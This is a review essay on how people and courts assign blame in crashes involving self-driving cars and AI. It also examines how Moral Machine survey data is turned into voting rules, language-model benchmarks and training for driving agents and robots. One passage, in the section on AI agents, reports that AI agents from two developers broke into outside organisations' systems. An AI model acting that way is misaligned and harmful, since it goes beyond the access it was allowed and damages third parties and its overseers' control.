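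This doesn't explain Awad and Levine's results for crashes in which one driver wrongly overrode the other's correct decision. Only one driver was at fault, so Franklin and colleagues' results would suggest more blame for a machine, but participants blamed the driver at fault about equally whether it was a machine or a human. Perhaps the error was so obvious that it left little room for a difference. Franklin and colleagues' second study was similarly inconclusive for mistakes in simple situations.

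### Blaming a car that did nothing wrong

In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2023), Julian De Freitas and his colleagues report that when somebody else causes a crash involving a self-driving car, people still hold the car's maker more liable than they would hold either the maker or the driver of an ordinary car.

The proposed explanation is that people notice that the person in the self-driving car wasn't in control, imagine the same crash with that person driving, and assume he would have braked or swerved in time. They then conclude that the technology stopped him from protecting himself from a danger he hadn't caused. People who distrust self-driving cars are more likely to reason this way.

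This prediction is more worrying for a manufacturer than Franklin and colleagues', because a company can reduce its own cars' mistakes but can't stop other people from driving into its cars.

### The studies disagree about shared control too

A study of partly automated cars also directly conflicts with Awad and Levine's result for shared control. In the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle’s Automated System More Than Its Driver*, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, however, reports that people blame drivers even for crashes they couldn't reasonably have avoided. People are bad at supervising a machine for long periods, and a driver whose attention has drifted may not have time to work out what is happening when the automation suddenly fails.

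The choice of parties listed in a questionnaire also affects the results. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people divided blame among the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer and the government. For fully automated cars, they put little blame on the user and a lot on the manufacturer and government. A questionnaire that listed only the car and its user would not have measured the government's share.

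Before looking at any real crash, we need to know who was in control and who made a mistake. Without those details, we could defensibly summarize the vignette research as predicting either that people blame the machine less or that they blame it more.

### The death in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Neither the car nor the driver reacted in time, so the crash closely resembles Awad and Levine's key vignette.

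The safety driver faced worse consequences than Uber. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) reports that a county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges and that the company settled with Herzberg's relatives. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Press coverage had focused on how distracted she was.

Awad and Levine cite public reaction to the Tempe crash and to a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 as evidence that their findings have external validity. The Tesla crash is weak support because it happened before they ran their studies, and they say it helped suggest the question. The Tempe crash is a better test because they collected the data for their first two studies in 2017, before it happened.

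Still, the reaction in Tempe may have had little to do with bias. In the vignette, both drivers fail in the same way, so any extra blame for the human comes from her being human rather than a machine. The real safety driver was watching a show on her phone. People who blamed her more than the car may have thought she was more negligent, and may have blamed a human co-driver just as much for doing the same.

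Official investigators also didn't blame only the driver. According to *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, criticised both the driver's inattention and Uber's safety culture. It also faulted the pedestrian, Herzberg, for crossing outside a crosswalk.

After the 2016 crash that killed a Tesla driver, the company said that neither he nor Autopilot had detected a white lorry against a bright sky. Rumours soon spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for this. The federal road safety regulator did not find Tesla at fault, and Awad and colleagues add that the man's family didn't hold the car responsible. People's readiness to believe an unfounded story about the driver is harder to explain in other ways and is what one would expect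 if people look for a human to blame, though this is only one rumour about one crash.

BBC Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* offers some informal evidence from a classroom. A teacher describes giving students what appears to be the Tempe case, with hints about the limits of human attention and no mention of the driver's phone. About half still blamed the driver rather than the company. The other half presumably didn't, so this is better evidence that people disagree about the case than that they share a general bias.

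### Cruise and the question of fault

The 2023 Cruise accident in San Francisco began like De Freitas and colleagues' scenario. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then hit her. According to a University of San Francisco case study (2024), first responders found her pinned under the car's left rear wheel, with nobody inside the car and no other vehicle around, and had to contact a remote operator to disable it. The next day, Cruise announced that its car was not at fault, and a recording from the car did show that the other driver had hit her first.

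However, the Cruise car also dragged her after the collision. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman accuses the company of trying to hide the part of the event that seemed most clearly its own fault. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month.

People could therefore have been angry about the first impact, the dragging, or what Cruise disclosed. De Freitas and colleagues' prediction concerns only the first impact. The backlash after the accident is consistent with that prediction, but it would have been just as likely if people never blamed a faultless car.

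An earlier collision matches the prediction better. In Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car*, a rider who collided with a Cruise car sued its owner, General Motors, for more than $75,000. General Motors told the state that a traffic report had found him at fault for trying to overtake on the right. But his lawsuit can't be treated like a survey answer about blame, because injured people have a financial reason to sue whomever they blame, and a car company has more money than most drivers.

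Both cases also depend on who establishes the facts. A vignette can state that the car did nothing wrong, and the participant has to accept it. After a real crash, the first account often comes from the company, which has an interest in blaming somebody else. Koopman mentions a case in which two of a robotaxi company's cars hit a vehicle that was being towed. The company's report blamed the tow truck for positioning the vehicle "improperly", but the company later recalled its cars to fix the problem. The newsletter Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* notes that Tesla withheld the descriptions of all fifteen of its reported robotaxi crashes as confidential business information, which can keep the public from hearing about mistakes and reacting to them.

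### What a jury decided about Tesla

In 2025, a Florida jury found against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash but assigned more of the fault to the driver. This fits Awad and Levine's finding that people blame the human more than the machine when both make mistakes, but not their stronger prediction that juries would tend to absolve the manufacturer.

The verdict fits legal scholarship at least as well, and a reader could have predicted a split without moral psychology. Burke Robertson (2024) argues that existing product liability law allows courts to divide responsibility. When drivers believe carmakers' advertising that their automation is trustworthy, and then can't take back control quickly enough, Burke Robertson expects the manufacturer to face primary liability, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's own fault. Five years before the verdict, Marchant and Bazzi also concluded that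 manufacturers had good reason to worry about liability.

We also can't use the jury's percentages to test the main claim that a machine gets less blame because a human shares control. We would need to know how much fault the same jury would have assigned to Tesla if the car had been fully automated. Awad and Levine could make that comparison because they wrote both versions of the story.

### Why real cases are weak tests

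Prosecutors and courts decide legal questions rather than rate blame. A prosecutor who declines to charge a company may think it behaved terribly but doubt that the evidence proves a crime. A jury may hold a car manufacturer liable for a defect or misleading advertising without comparing the car to a human driver.

The cases that reach a verdict are also unusual. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives, so no jury decided how much they should receive. Companies have most reason to settle when they expect to lose, and if they often do so, the remaining verdicts will make juries look more lenient toward manufacturers than they would have been across all crashes. Journalists also tend to report cases that are deadly, new or strange.

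There are also very few cases. If each had only two possible outcomes, a theory with no predictive value would still get three out of three right one time in eight.

The decision-makers also differ from survey participants. Jurors hear days of evidence and discuss it with each other, and companies influence opinion before jurors hear any of it. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* recounts that after the first serious crashes in 2016, Google accepted partial responsibility for its self-driving car's collision with a bus, while Tesla stressed that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility". Two people with the same moral views could blame different parties because they had heard from different companies.

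Awad and Levine acknowledge some of these problems. They note that real accident reports contain more upsetting details than their vignettes, and that columnists and community leaders will influence what people think. Like Bostyn and Roets, they argue that vignettes may be a better guide to real judgments than to real actions. That seems right for people's first reactions to a headline, but less so for their judgments after months of reporting.

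Researchers can get closer to the courtroom and still keep a controlled comparison by giving vignettes to people who work there. Rachlinski's *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* reports how 933 trial judges assessed an accident that was identical except for whether the car was self-driving or driven by a human. The judges assigned more liability to the self-driving car. They decide real cases, so their answers deserve more weight than those of another online sample, and the difference is in the same direction as in Franklin and colleagues' results. However, the accident was hypothetical, so there was no real victim and no lawyer arguing the other side.

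### Taking the AI off the list

Many survey participants blame AI systems, even though an AI system can't pay damages and American courts don't treat it as a legal person that can be at fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people redistribute that blame when they learn that none can be assigned to the AI.

Researchers recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four stories about harm involving generative AI. The stories covered a fake kidnapping scam, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted data. After brief training on what counts as legal fault, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI wasn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

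The first time, 36% of participants who passed the attention checks assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. They did so more often when the company deploying the AI had helped cause the harm. About 40% of answers about the leaked manuscript blamed the AI, compared with about 10% of those about the weight-loss plan.

Three participants happened to give identical first answers about the manuscript, then reacted differently to losing the AI as an option.

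| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A moved all of the AI's share to the company that deployed it. Participant B scaled the other three shares up to 100%, keeping their proportions the same. Participant C raised the victim's and user's shares and reduced the company's.

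Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of blame goes to the victim or user instead of the company. Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%) under the stricter standard, by which the company should absorb the AI's whole share, as an employer does for an employee. It leaked in 26 of 95 (27%) under the looser standard, which allows for scaling up as participant B did.

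The gap between 73% and 27% mostly reflects different opinions about what should happen to the AI's share. The 27% is the better measure of whether people shift blame towards the humans nearest the machine, but some of it may be ordinary inconsistency. A leak was anything more than a tenth of the AI's original share (or one percentage point, if that was greater), so a two-point change would have counted for these three participants. The study had no group that answered the same question twice. People often revise their answers when nothing has changed, so such a group would show how much of the leakage comes from removing the AI.

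How people divide blame affects how much money victims receive. Under a rule that reduces compensation in line with the victim's own fault, a victim with $100,000 in losses would have been entitled to $90,000 based on participant C's first answer and $75,000 based on the second. A victim may also receive less than they are owed if blame shifts to a user who can't pay.

The last part of the experiment tested whether legal rules change people's findings of fault. Some mock jurors learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies victims any compensation if they are even slightly at fault. A calculator showed them the financial result of each answer. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from people who hadn't learned about such a rule. Explaining the law may therefore have little effect on how people assign blame, even though the law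 can greatly change the compensation that results. These participants decided alone and online, and a jury that deliberates together might behave differently.

### AI agents that broke into other systems

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations, and Nguyen and colleagues cite these incidents as a reason to settle who is liable for such harm. The incidents don't fit the crash studies well, because a car with shared control has an obvious human to blame behind the wheel. An agent may do most of its work with nobody watching, and the nearest human may be an engineer who set up a test hours earlier.

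Regulators and legislators addressed the companies. We can learn little from this about whom ordinary people blame, because officials can't fine an AI agent or call it to a hearing. A survey could find out by listing the agent, the company, its engineers and the hacked organisation as separate answers, and leaving the agent off the list for half of the respondents. If removing the agent shifts blame to the remaining options, as happened among the mock jurors, some of it would go to the hacked organisation, perhaps for having weak passwords.

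## How are survey judgments turned into rules or tests for AI systems?

Researchers have used people's answers to the Moral Machine survey to create a decision rule for self-driving cars, a standard for evaluating language models, and a benchmark for robots controlled by those models. A smaller project trained a driving agent directly on people's opinions of crashes. None of the researchers report using their results in a vehicle on public roads, although a carmaker could use the data without disclosing it.

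### A rule for the car

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed letting the public's predicted votes decide what a self-driving car does in an unavoidable crash. They argued that since ethicists can't agree on the right principles, engineers can use people's combined opinions. Three of the Moral Machine's researchers took part, and the system uses about 18 million choices made by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. The system works in four steps.

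1. Ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Use each person's choices to build a model of their preferences.
3. Combine the individual models into one.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the combined model to predict how people would vote, and pick the winner.

The researchers meant the last step only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

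The second step describes each outcome as a list of features, such as the number of victims and their ages, and gives each person a weight for each feature. People don't always choose the outcome that scores higher on their own weights, so the model adds some randomness:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ(β · (x − y))

Here β is the person's list of weights, x and y are the features of the two outcomes, and Φ uses the normal curve to turn a difference in score into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. Suppose someone has a weight of 0.6 for sparing a young group and 0.4 for each life spared. Sparing one child scores 1.0 (0.6 + 0.4) and sparing two elderly people scores 0.8 (0.4 + 0.4). The difference is 0.2, so the model predicts that this person will spare the child 58% of the time.

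Noothigattu and colleagues combine the models by averaging people's weights. This can produce a rule that most people disagree with, as in this invented example with three people and one feature.

| | Weight for youth | Predicted chance of sparing the young |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.2 | 58% |
| Ben | 0.2 | 58% |
| Carla | −0.9 | 18% |
| Average of the weights | −0.17 | 43% |

Two of the three lean towards sparing the young, but a car using the average would spare the old every time. This result is defensible because, if all three judged many such crashes, only about 45% of their answers would spare the young. Carla favours the old much more consistently than the other two favour the young.

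Carla's weight is large because the model assumes the same amount of randomness in everyone's answers, so more consistent answers produce larger weights. She may be consistent because she cares a lot about old people, but she may also pay more attention, or apply one simple rule while Anna and Ben consider who was crossing legally. Averaging the weights treats all of these as strength of feeling. One remedy is to scale everyone's weights to the same overall size. With a single feature, Anna and Ben would then count as +1 and Carla as −1, and the car would spare the young.

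Changing the voting rule in the fourth step wouldn't help, because the averaging already determines the result. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for models like theirs, many common voting rules accept the outcome with the highest average score. This makes the system fast, since the car only has to add up scores.

Each person's model is also based on only about 14 choices. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that Noothigattu's team got more accurate predictions by grouping people by country, and suggests that cultural similarity might be the reason. The improvement could also come from having thousands of answers per model instead of 14.

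### What happens to a minority

Averaging can also give minorities too little influence when everyone's weights have the same overall size. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) imagined a population split into a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group holding the same views. They calculated how often the averaged rule would match the minority's judgment when the two groups disagreed.

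Each group's weights can be pictured as an arrow. The share of dilemmas on which the two groups disagree is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees, so it rises from zero when the arrows point the same way to 100% when they point in opposite directions. The averaged arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. For a minority of 30%, this geometry gives the following results.

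| Share of dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Share of those disputes that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| Half | 26% |
| Five sixths | 13% |

So the minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it loses most when the groups are furthest apart, which is when it most needs protection. The minority would do even worse under a separate majority vote on each dilemma, because it would lose every dispute.

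The results change if people misreport their preferences to influence the rule. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can exaggerate its position until the average matches what it wants. The minority may then exaggerate too, and sometimes the two groups never reach a point where neither could gain by changing its report. Whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

Moral Machine visitors had little reason to answer strategically, because they were playing an online game. People who knew that their answers would program real cars might behave differently, and a cycling club or a carmakers' association could easily organise a campaign. But manipulating a rule by judging a dozen pictures of crashes would be harder than in the analysis, where each group reports its weights directly.

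One way to remove the incentive to lie about preferences is to pick one person at random and follow theirs. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes on average. But two identical crashes could end differently because the draw picked different people, which would be hard to explain to a victim's family.

### Countries as voters

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) examines which policies a society should rule out before making a final choice. In one test, the voters were 137 countries, each with 24 weights based on its Moral Machine visitors' choices. The researchers simulated 60 elections, each with 100 randomly generated driving policies.

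One study compared several ways of deciding which policies were acceptable. A majority threshold keeps any policy that at least half of the countries approve. A minority veto lets a group of countries block policies that all its members disapprove of and rank near the bottom. Larger groups can block more policies.

The minority veto alone was too permissive. In every election it kept at least one policy that most countries disapproved of, and the least popular policy it kept typically had approval from only 28% of countries. A compromise rule, which makes a policy easier to veto when fewer countries approve of it, protected minorities and kept only policies with majority approval.

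The majority threshold, however, never kept a Moral Machine policy that a minority could have blocked with its proportional share of veto power. In a similar test with people's views on allocating kidneys, it kept such a policy in 37 of 60 elections. The Moral Machine countries seem to have agreed too much for the problem to arise, and every election included at least one policy that all 137 countries approved. This fits the earlier finding that countries differ more in the strength of their preferences than in their direction.

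A majority rule might still not be safe for minorities in practice. Each country has a single set of weights, so even a large minority within a country has no separate vote in the election, and all countries count equally. Dong and colleagues also inferred which policies each country would approve, for example by assuming that it would accept the 20% of policies that scored highest on its weights.

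### Measuring a language model's distance from people

Researchers also put Moral Machine dilemmas to language models. They describe thousands of crashes in text, ask the model to choose each time, and calculate its nine AMCEs, the average effects of features such as age on who is spared. They then combine the differences between the model and the site's human visitors into one distance:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

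Each m is one of the model's AMCEs, and each h is the matching human AMCE. A distance of zero would mean that all nine of the model's AMCEs equaled the human ones.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (January 2026) tested 75 versions of language models on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to about a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models tended to give answers closer to those of humans, and each tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger.

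Model size accounted for only about half of the variation in how close models were to people's judgments. Some small models were much closer than others of similar size. Models that reason at length before answering were closer than their size alone would predict, especially the smaller ones. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but 95% of the models tested had come out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a trend to appear. The sizes of the GPT and Claude models were estimated by outsiders, because their developers don't publish them.

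A small distance shows that a model's average choices resemble those of Moral Machine visitors. It is much less clear whether that resemblance makes the model better, as the distances for three imaginary models suggest.

| Imaginary model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin in every dilemma | 1.07 |
| Always saves humans over pets and more lives over fewer, otherwise tosses a coin | 0.98 |
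| Ignores age, gender, fitness and status, and matches people exactly on the other five preferences | 0.63 |

The second model follows a policy that many people would find reasonable, but it scores barely better than chance. The third can't get closer than 0.63 unless it discriminates between people. A developer could improve its score by making it favour executives over homeless people, which most participants in Bigman and Gray's surveys rejected when they could choose equal treatment.

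The measure also penalises a model for consistently saving the larger group. Visitors did so only about three quarters of the time, so a model that sometimes saves the smaller group is closer to the human average.

Two models can be the same distance from human judgments for opposite reasons, if one favours the young more than people do and the other favours them less. The Moral Machine's results have also been public since 2018, so a model's training data may include them. The distances measure resemblance to answers in a forced-choice survey, not what a model would do in charge of a vehicle. They therefore don't support the suggestion in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* that larger models are more reliable where ethical failures have serious consequences.

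### Training on a principle

Developers can also train a model on a principle they have chosen, then use crash dilemmas to see what judgments it leads to. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. Their training data came from calculating the best moves in economic games, not from survey answers. One such game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. One version of GPT-4o learned the moves of a purely selfish player, and another learned those of a player who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

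Both versions then endorsed self-driving cars that save more lives. The selfish version became less willing to buy one when family members would be at risk, while the moral version gave the same answer whoever was in the car. GPT-4o without the extra training consistently put other people ahead of the buyer.

Lu and colleagues compared these answers with human ones but did not aim to match them. Their method therefore avoids having to average conflicting opinions. However, the developer must still choose the principle, and a short game-theoretic argument won't persuade everyone that the choice was a good one.

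### Training on people's ratings

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a driving agent on human feedback. In each of 200 invented emergencies, described as lists of numbers, the agent chose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Two people with no training in ethics looked at pairs of responses and picked the one they thought more ethical. A second program, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices, and its predictions made up 70% of the agent's reward. The other 30% came from basic safety rules.

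The agent chose the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians in only 42.5% of test cases. When the researchers trained it on the other rewards alone, without the human feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

Their explanation is that the raters preferred doing nothing, or sacrificing the car's occupants, to steering harm towards somebody else, and that the agent picked up this bias. This is plausible, because people often judge harmful actions more severely than harmful inaction, but it doesn't fit the agent's behaviour well. The agent never swerved left, which was the correct choice in half of the 200 emergencies, yet it did swerve right. A bias towards inaction should discourage swerving in both directions.

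Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted, learning accidental quirks in the ratings as if they were real preferences. Overfitting could explain an odd aversion to the left at least as well. The comparison of 42.5% with 90.3% may also exaggerate the damage, because the first figure comes from the end of training and the second is a peak. With 40 test emergencies, no single test could produce a score of 90.3%.

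Human feedback clearly changed what the agent learned, but the experiment can't separate the raters' moral views from noise. With only two raters, it also can't show what the public would teach a car. The raters also hadn't agreed that hitting the fewest pedestrians was the right rule, so a low score against that rule doesn't necessarily mean the agent failed to learn what they wanted.

### Testing robots against country scores

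*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* used the Moral Machine to test whether language models would make robots behave differently in different countries. The prompts told a model that it was running a robot and had to decide whom to help first, though the study used no physical robots. In a hotel evacuation, for example, the model had to choose between helping three wheelchair users first and helping one. Four models made 57,600 such choices in total for the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, in each country's main language.

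The researchers compared the choices with country scores from the Moral Machine's website, which rescales the original AMCEs:

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) ÷ (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

The country with the weakest preference always gets 0 and the one with the strongest always gets 1. For sparing more people, the United States scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's score corresponds to an AMCE of 0.374, which is still a clear preference. The paper explains that a score of 0 doesn't mean indifference, but it also describes 0.50 as the median country's preference. Under the formula, 0.50 is the midpoint between the weakest and strongest preferences, which may differ noticeably from the median.

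Because the scores depend on the extremes, one unusual place can shift every other place's score. The strongest preference for sparing the young came from Guernsey, a small island in the English Channel, followed by Réunion in the Indian Ocean. Including these two places changes the four countries' age scores by up to 0.12, but the order of the countries stays the same, and the audit's main test uses only the order.

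That test checks, for each pair of countries, whether the model favoured, say, the larger group more often in the country with the stronger preference for it. The score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect match scores 1, and an equal number of right and wrong pairs scores 0. The four models together scored 0.086, and the best, Mistral Large, scored 0.315.

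Telling the models which country they were in made no overall difference. Adding examples of local attitudes raised the combined score to 0.319, but the researchers had written those examples to match the country scores, so the examples contained part of the answer. Even then, they made the models worse at matching countries' preferences about group size.

The importance of a low score is debatable. In GPT-4o's choices between larger and smaller groups, 40 of 48 results showed no difference between countries, which counts as a failure in the audit. But visitors from all four countries preferred saving more people, so a robot that always helps the larger group first would fit the general preference in each. To reflect Japan's weaker preference, a robot would have to leave the larger group waiting more often in Japan than in the United States. The survey doesn't show that anyone in Japan wants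 that, and the researchers say the scores describe tendencies, not what robots should do.

The audit's most practical finding, which doesn't depend on the country scores, is that models can differ widely in how they treat status. In the English-language choices about status, such as whether to rebook a celebrity or an ordinary traveller first, DeepSeek R1 favoured the higher-status person 3% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite 90% of the time. The prompts always listed the higher-status person first, which may have affected these figures. Even so, an airport that switched its robots from one model to the other could unintentionally reverse its policy on who gets help first.

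## Should public answers to vignettes decide which values AI systems are given?

Public answers should inform the choice of values but not decide it. Developers and governments can use them to predict which machine decisions will make people angry. But the answers are a poor source of instructions, because a majority can be prejudiced and a survey about whom a car should kill leaves out most of the ways to keep people alive. German and EU law already forbid self-driving cars from acting on one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine results, sparing the young over the old.

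### The argument for asking

The case for using survey answers runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems will make choices that affect nearly everyone, including people who never agreed to use them.
2. People should have a say in choices that affect them.
3. Surveys show what those people want.
4. So surveys should inform the design of AI systems.

The second premise is the argument's main moral claim. A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian who had no part in writing its rules, and its engineers have no special right to write them for her. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, add that the public must have some part in making policy in a democracy. They treat public support as one reason in favour of a policy, which other reasons can outweigh.

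However, citizens also have a say without answering a survey when they elect the people who write road safety law, and those laws can be legitimate even when most people polled would oppose them.

The conclusion is also only that public answers should inform the choice of values. To conclude that they should decide it, someone would have to assume that a machine should do whatever most people want. Much of the criticism is aimed at that assumption.

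### Machines that people refuse to use

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, three of the Moral Machine's researchers, make a more practical argument in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*. They point out that even perfect ethical rules do no good in a machine that nobody will use. People can refuse to buy a self-driving car, decline to register as organ donors, or elect judges who promise not to use sentencing algorithms.

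Their 2016 survey about self-driving cars shows the problem. As Savulescu and colleagues report it, 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But they rated their willingness to buy a car at about 50 out of 100 if it protects its passengers and 19 if it would sacrifice them.

Bonnefon and colleagues take no side on whether developers should adapt machines to public opinion or try to change it. They say that somebody has to find out what people will accept in either case. That is a good argument for measuring public opinion, but it doesn't show that anyone should follow that opinion.

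It also gives the most influence to people who can refuse, such as car buyers, and not to pedestrians, who can't opt out of traffic. A company concerned only with keeping customers would therefore protect passengers. Savulescu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They don't want the market to decide, and they would accept incentives or even compulsion to get people into more ethical cars.

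Asking people about crash dilemmas might itself put them off self-driving cars. Furey and Hill (2020) make this charge in the title of their paper, *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*. Bonnefon and colleagues had already tested the idea with 369 Americans, who read three crash dilemmas either before or after rating their attitudes to self-driving cars. Among the 264 who had never heard of such dilemmas, reading them first made no clear difference to how excited or afraid they felt, how safe they expected the cars to be, or whether they would buy one.

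The result is reassuring but not conclusive. Excitement was about 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale among people who read the dilemmas first, and the margin of error includes a drop of nearly a full point. Reading three dilemmas in a survey is also much milder than reading years of headlines about cars that kill people.

### Popular and wrong

John Harris, a British philosopher, objects to treating a choice as morally permissible because it is popular. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), he describes four steps in the reasoning he attributes to the Moral Machine's researchers. They find out what the public prefers, present it to owners and manufacturers as the best solution, treat public agreement as a moral licence, and conclude that cars may kill people outside to save those inside. Harris thinks the experiment fails at every step.

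Harris argues that anyone who prefers one outcome of a moral dilemma has to give persuasive reasons for it, and that the number of people who share the preference isn't such a reason. His notes cite *R v Dudley and Stephens*, an 1884 English case about two shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a cabin boy. The court convicted them of murder even though many people sympathised with them.

His reconstruction is harsher than what the researchers wrote, since they said their data shouldn't be the final word. Its last step also doesn't fit their results, because visitors slightly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers. But his main point doesn't depend on either detail.

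Savulescu and colleagues point out that in smaller studies of trolley-style dilemmas, many people put compatriots before foreigners and some discriminate by race. The Moral Machine didn't ask about ethnicity, but they argue that if it had, and millions of visitors had favoured their own group, no government should have programmed that preference into cars.

According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hubert Etienne, another philosopher, considers the experiment's method and results unreliable, and expects machines that make ethically difficult decisions to do society more harm than good. In the abstract of a University of Oxford talk, *When AI ethics goes astray*, he warns that theories of computational social choice are a "great danger" to democracies. These theories concern how software can combine many people's preferences into one decision, as in the voting system for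 crashes that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed.

Averaging survey answers can give a minority even less influence than its share of the population, which is dangerous if nothing limits the result. But democracies count votes while protecting rights that no vote can remove, and a regulator could do the same with survey answers.

Savulescu and colleagues argue against leaving the choice to philosophers, who disagree about basic principles, rely on intuitions themselves, and also change their answers when someone rewords the question. They say this would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". This is a fair objection to ignoring the public altogether, but it doesn't show that the majority is right.

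### What the dilemma leaves out

Even an unprejudiced public's answers can mislead if the vignettes ask the wrong question. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that the Moral Machine does this, because "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy." Unlike one driver's decision to swerve, a rule in a car's software applies across a whole fleet, and people adjust their lives to it.

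A choice that looks right in a single crash may look different as a policy. If cars always swerved onto the pavement when somebody was in the road, the pavement would become more dangerous than the road, so sensible pedestrians would start walking in the road. A policy of sparing people who cross legally at the expense of jaywalkers would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking.

Jaques also objects that a forced choice hides the option of preventing the crash. A city can add crossings and guardrails and clear the sightlines around them. Jaques suggests that leaving the outcome to chance may be fairest for the few crashes that remain.

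Researchers could answer much of this objection by writing better questions. They could ask people to compare two policies over ten years, given the number of deaths under each, and include guardrails as an option. Jaques wonders whether a game about such questions could be as much fun as the Moral Machine.

Asking about policies still leaves a political problem. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* describes an argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that trolley cases treat car design as a purely moral problem. People who will never agree about ethics still have to share a road, so they also need laws they can all accept. A survey can show how much they disagree, but they need another process to reach a compromise.

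### Volunteers and what they know

In their letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*, Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) reject the experiment as a guide to policy. The sample alone is a good reason to agree, since the participants were website volunteers and mostly young men.

Savulescu and colleagues are less worried, because thousands of people from other groups also took part and gave similar answers, but those people were volunteers too. A random sample would fix most of the problem at modest cost, so the objection is to this evidence rather than to consulting the public.

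A representative sample can still be badly informed. In their later review, Bonnefon and colleagues describe a survey of US drivers in which the typical respondent ranked themselves in the top quarter. Respondents also thought that two thirds of crashes would be avoided if everyone drove like them, and they wanted self-driving cars to be far safer than the average human driver.

Demands like these can lead to deaths. In a representative German survey from the same review, people thought that human experts got 20–30% of predictions wrong when judging who would default on a loan or reoffend, which was probably an underestimate. They required machines to get less than 10% wrong. By that standard, they would reject a machine with a 15% error rate and keep an expert with a 30% error rate.

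### Rare crashes and everyday risk

Julian De Freitas and his co-authors argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that crash dilemmas are too contrived to be useful, and that no one's answers to them should inform engineering or policy.

In *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, Anthony and De Freitas (2019) write that they know of no evidence that human drivers ever face an instant choice between two deaths with no alternative. They add that a car is unlikely to detect personal details about the people in front of it, let alone their jobs, and that developers are teaching cars to track everything nearby and to slow down or swerve before they hit anyone. Anthony was then chief technology officer of Perceptive Automata, a company he had co-founded, so he knew the engineering but also had an interest in public trust.

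Davnall (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from physics in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*. Davnall argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how brakes and tyres work and how little the car would know. If so, a car in a real dilemma wouldn't need the public's moral preferences. De Freitas was also the lead author of a 2021 paper whose title gives an alternative to dilemmas, *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*.

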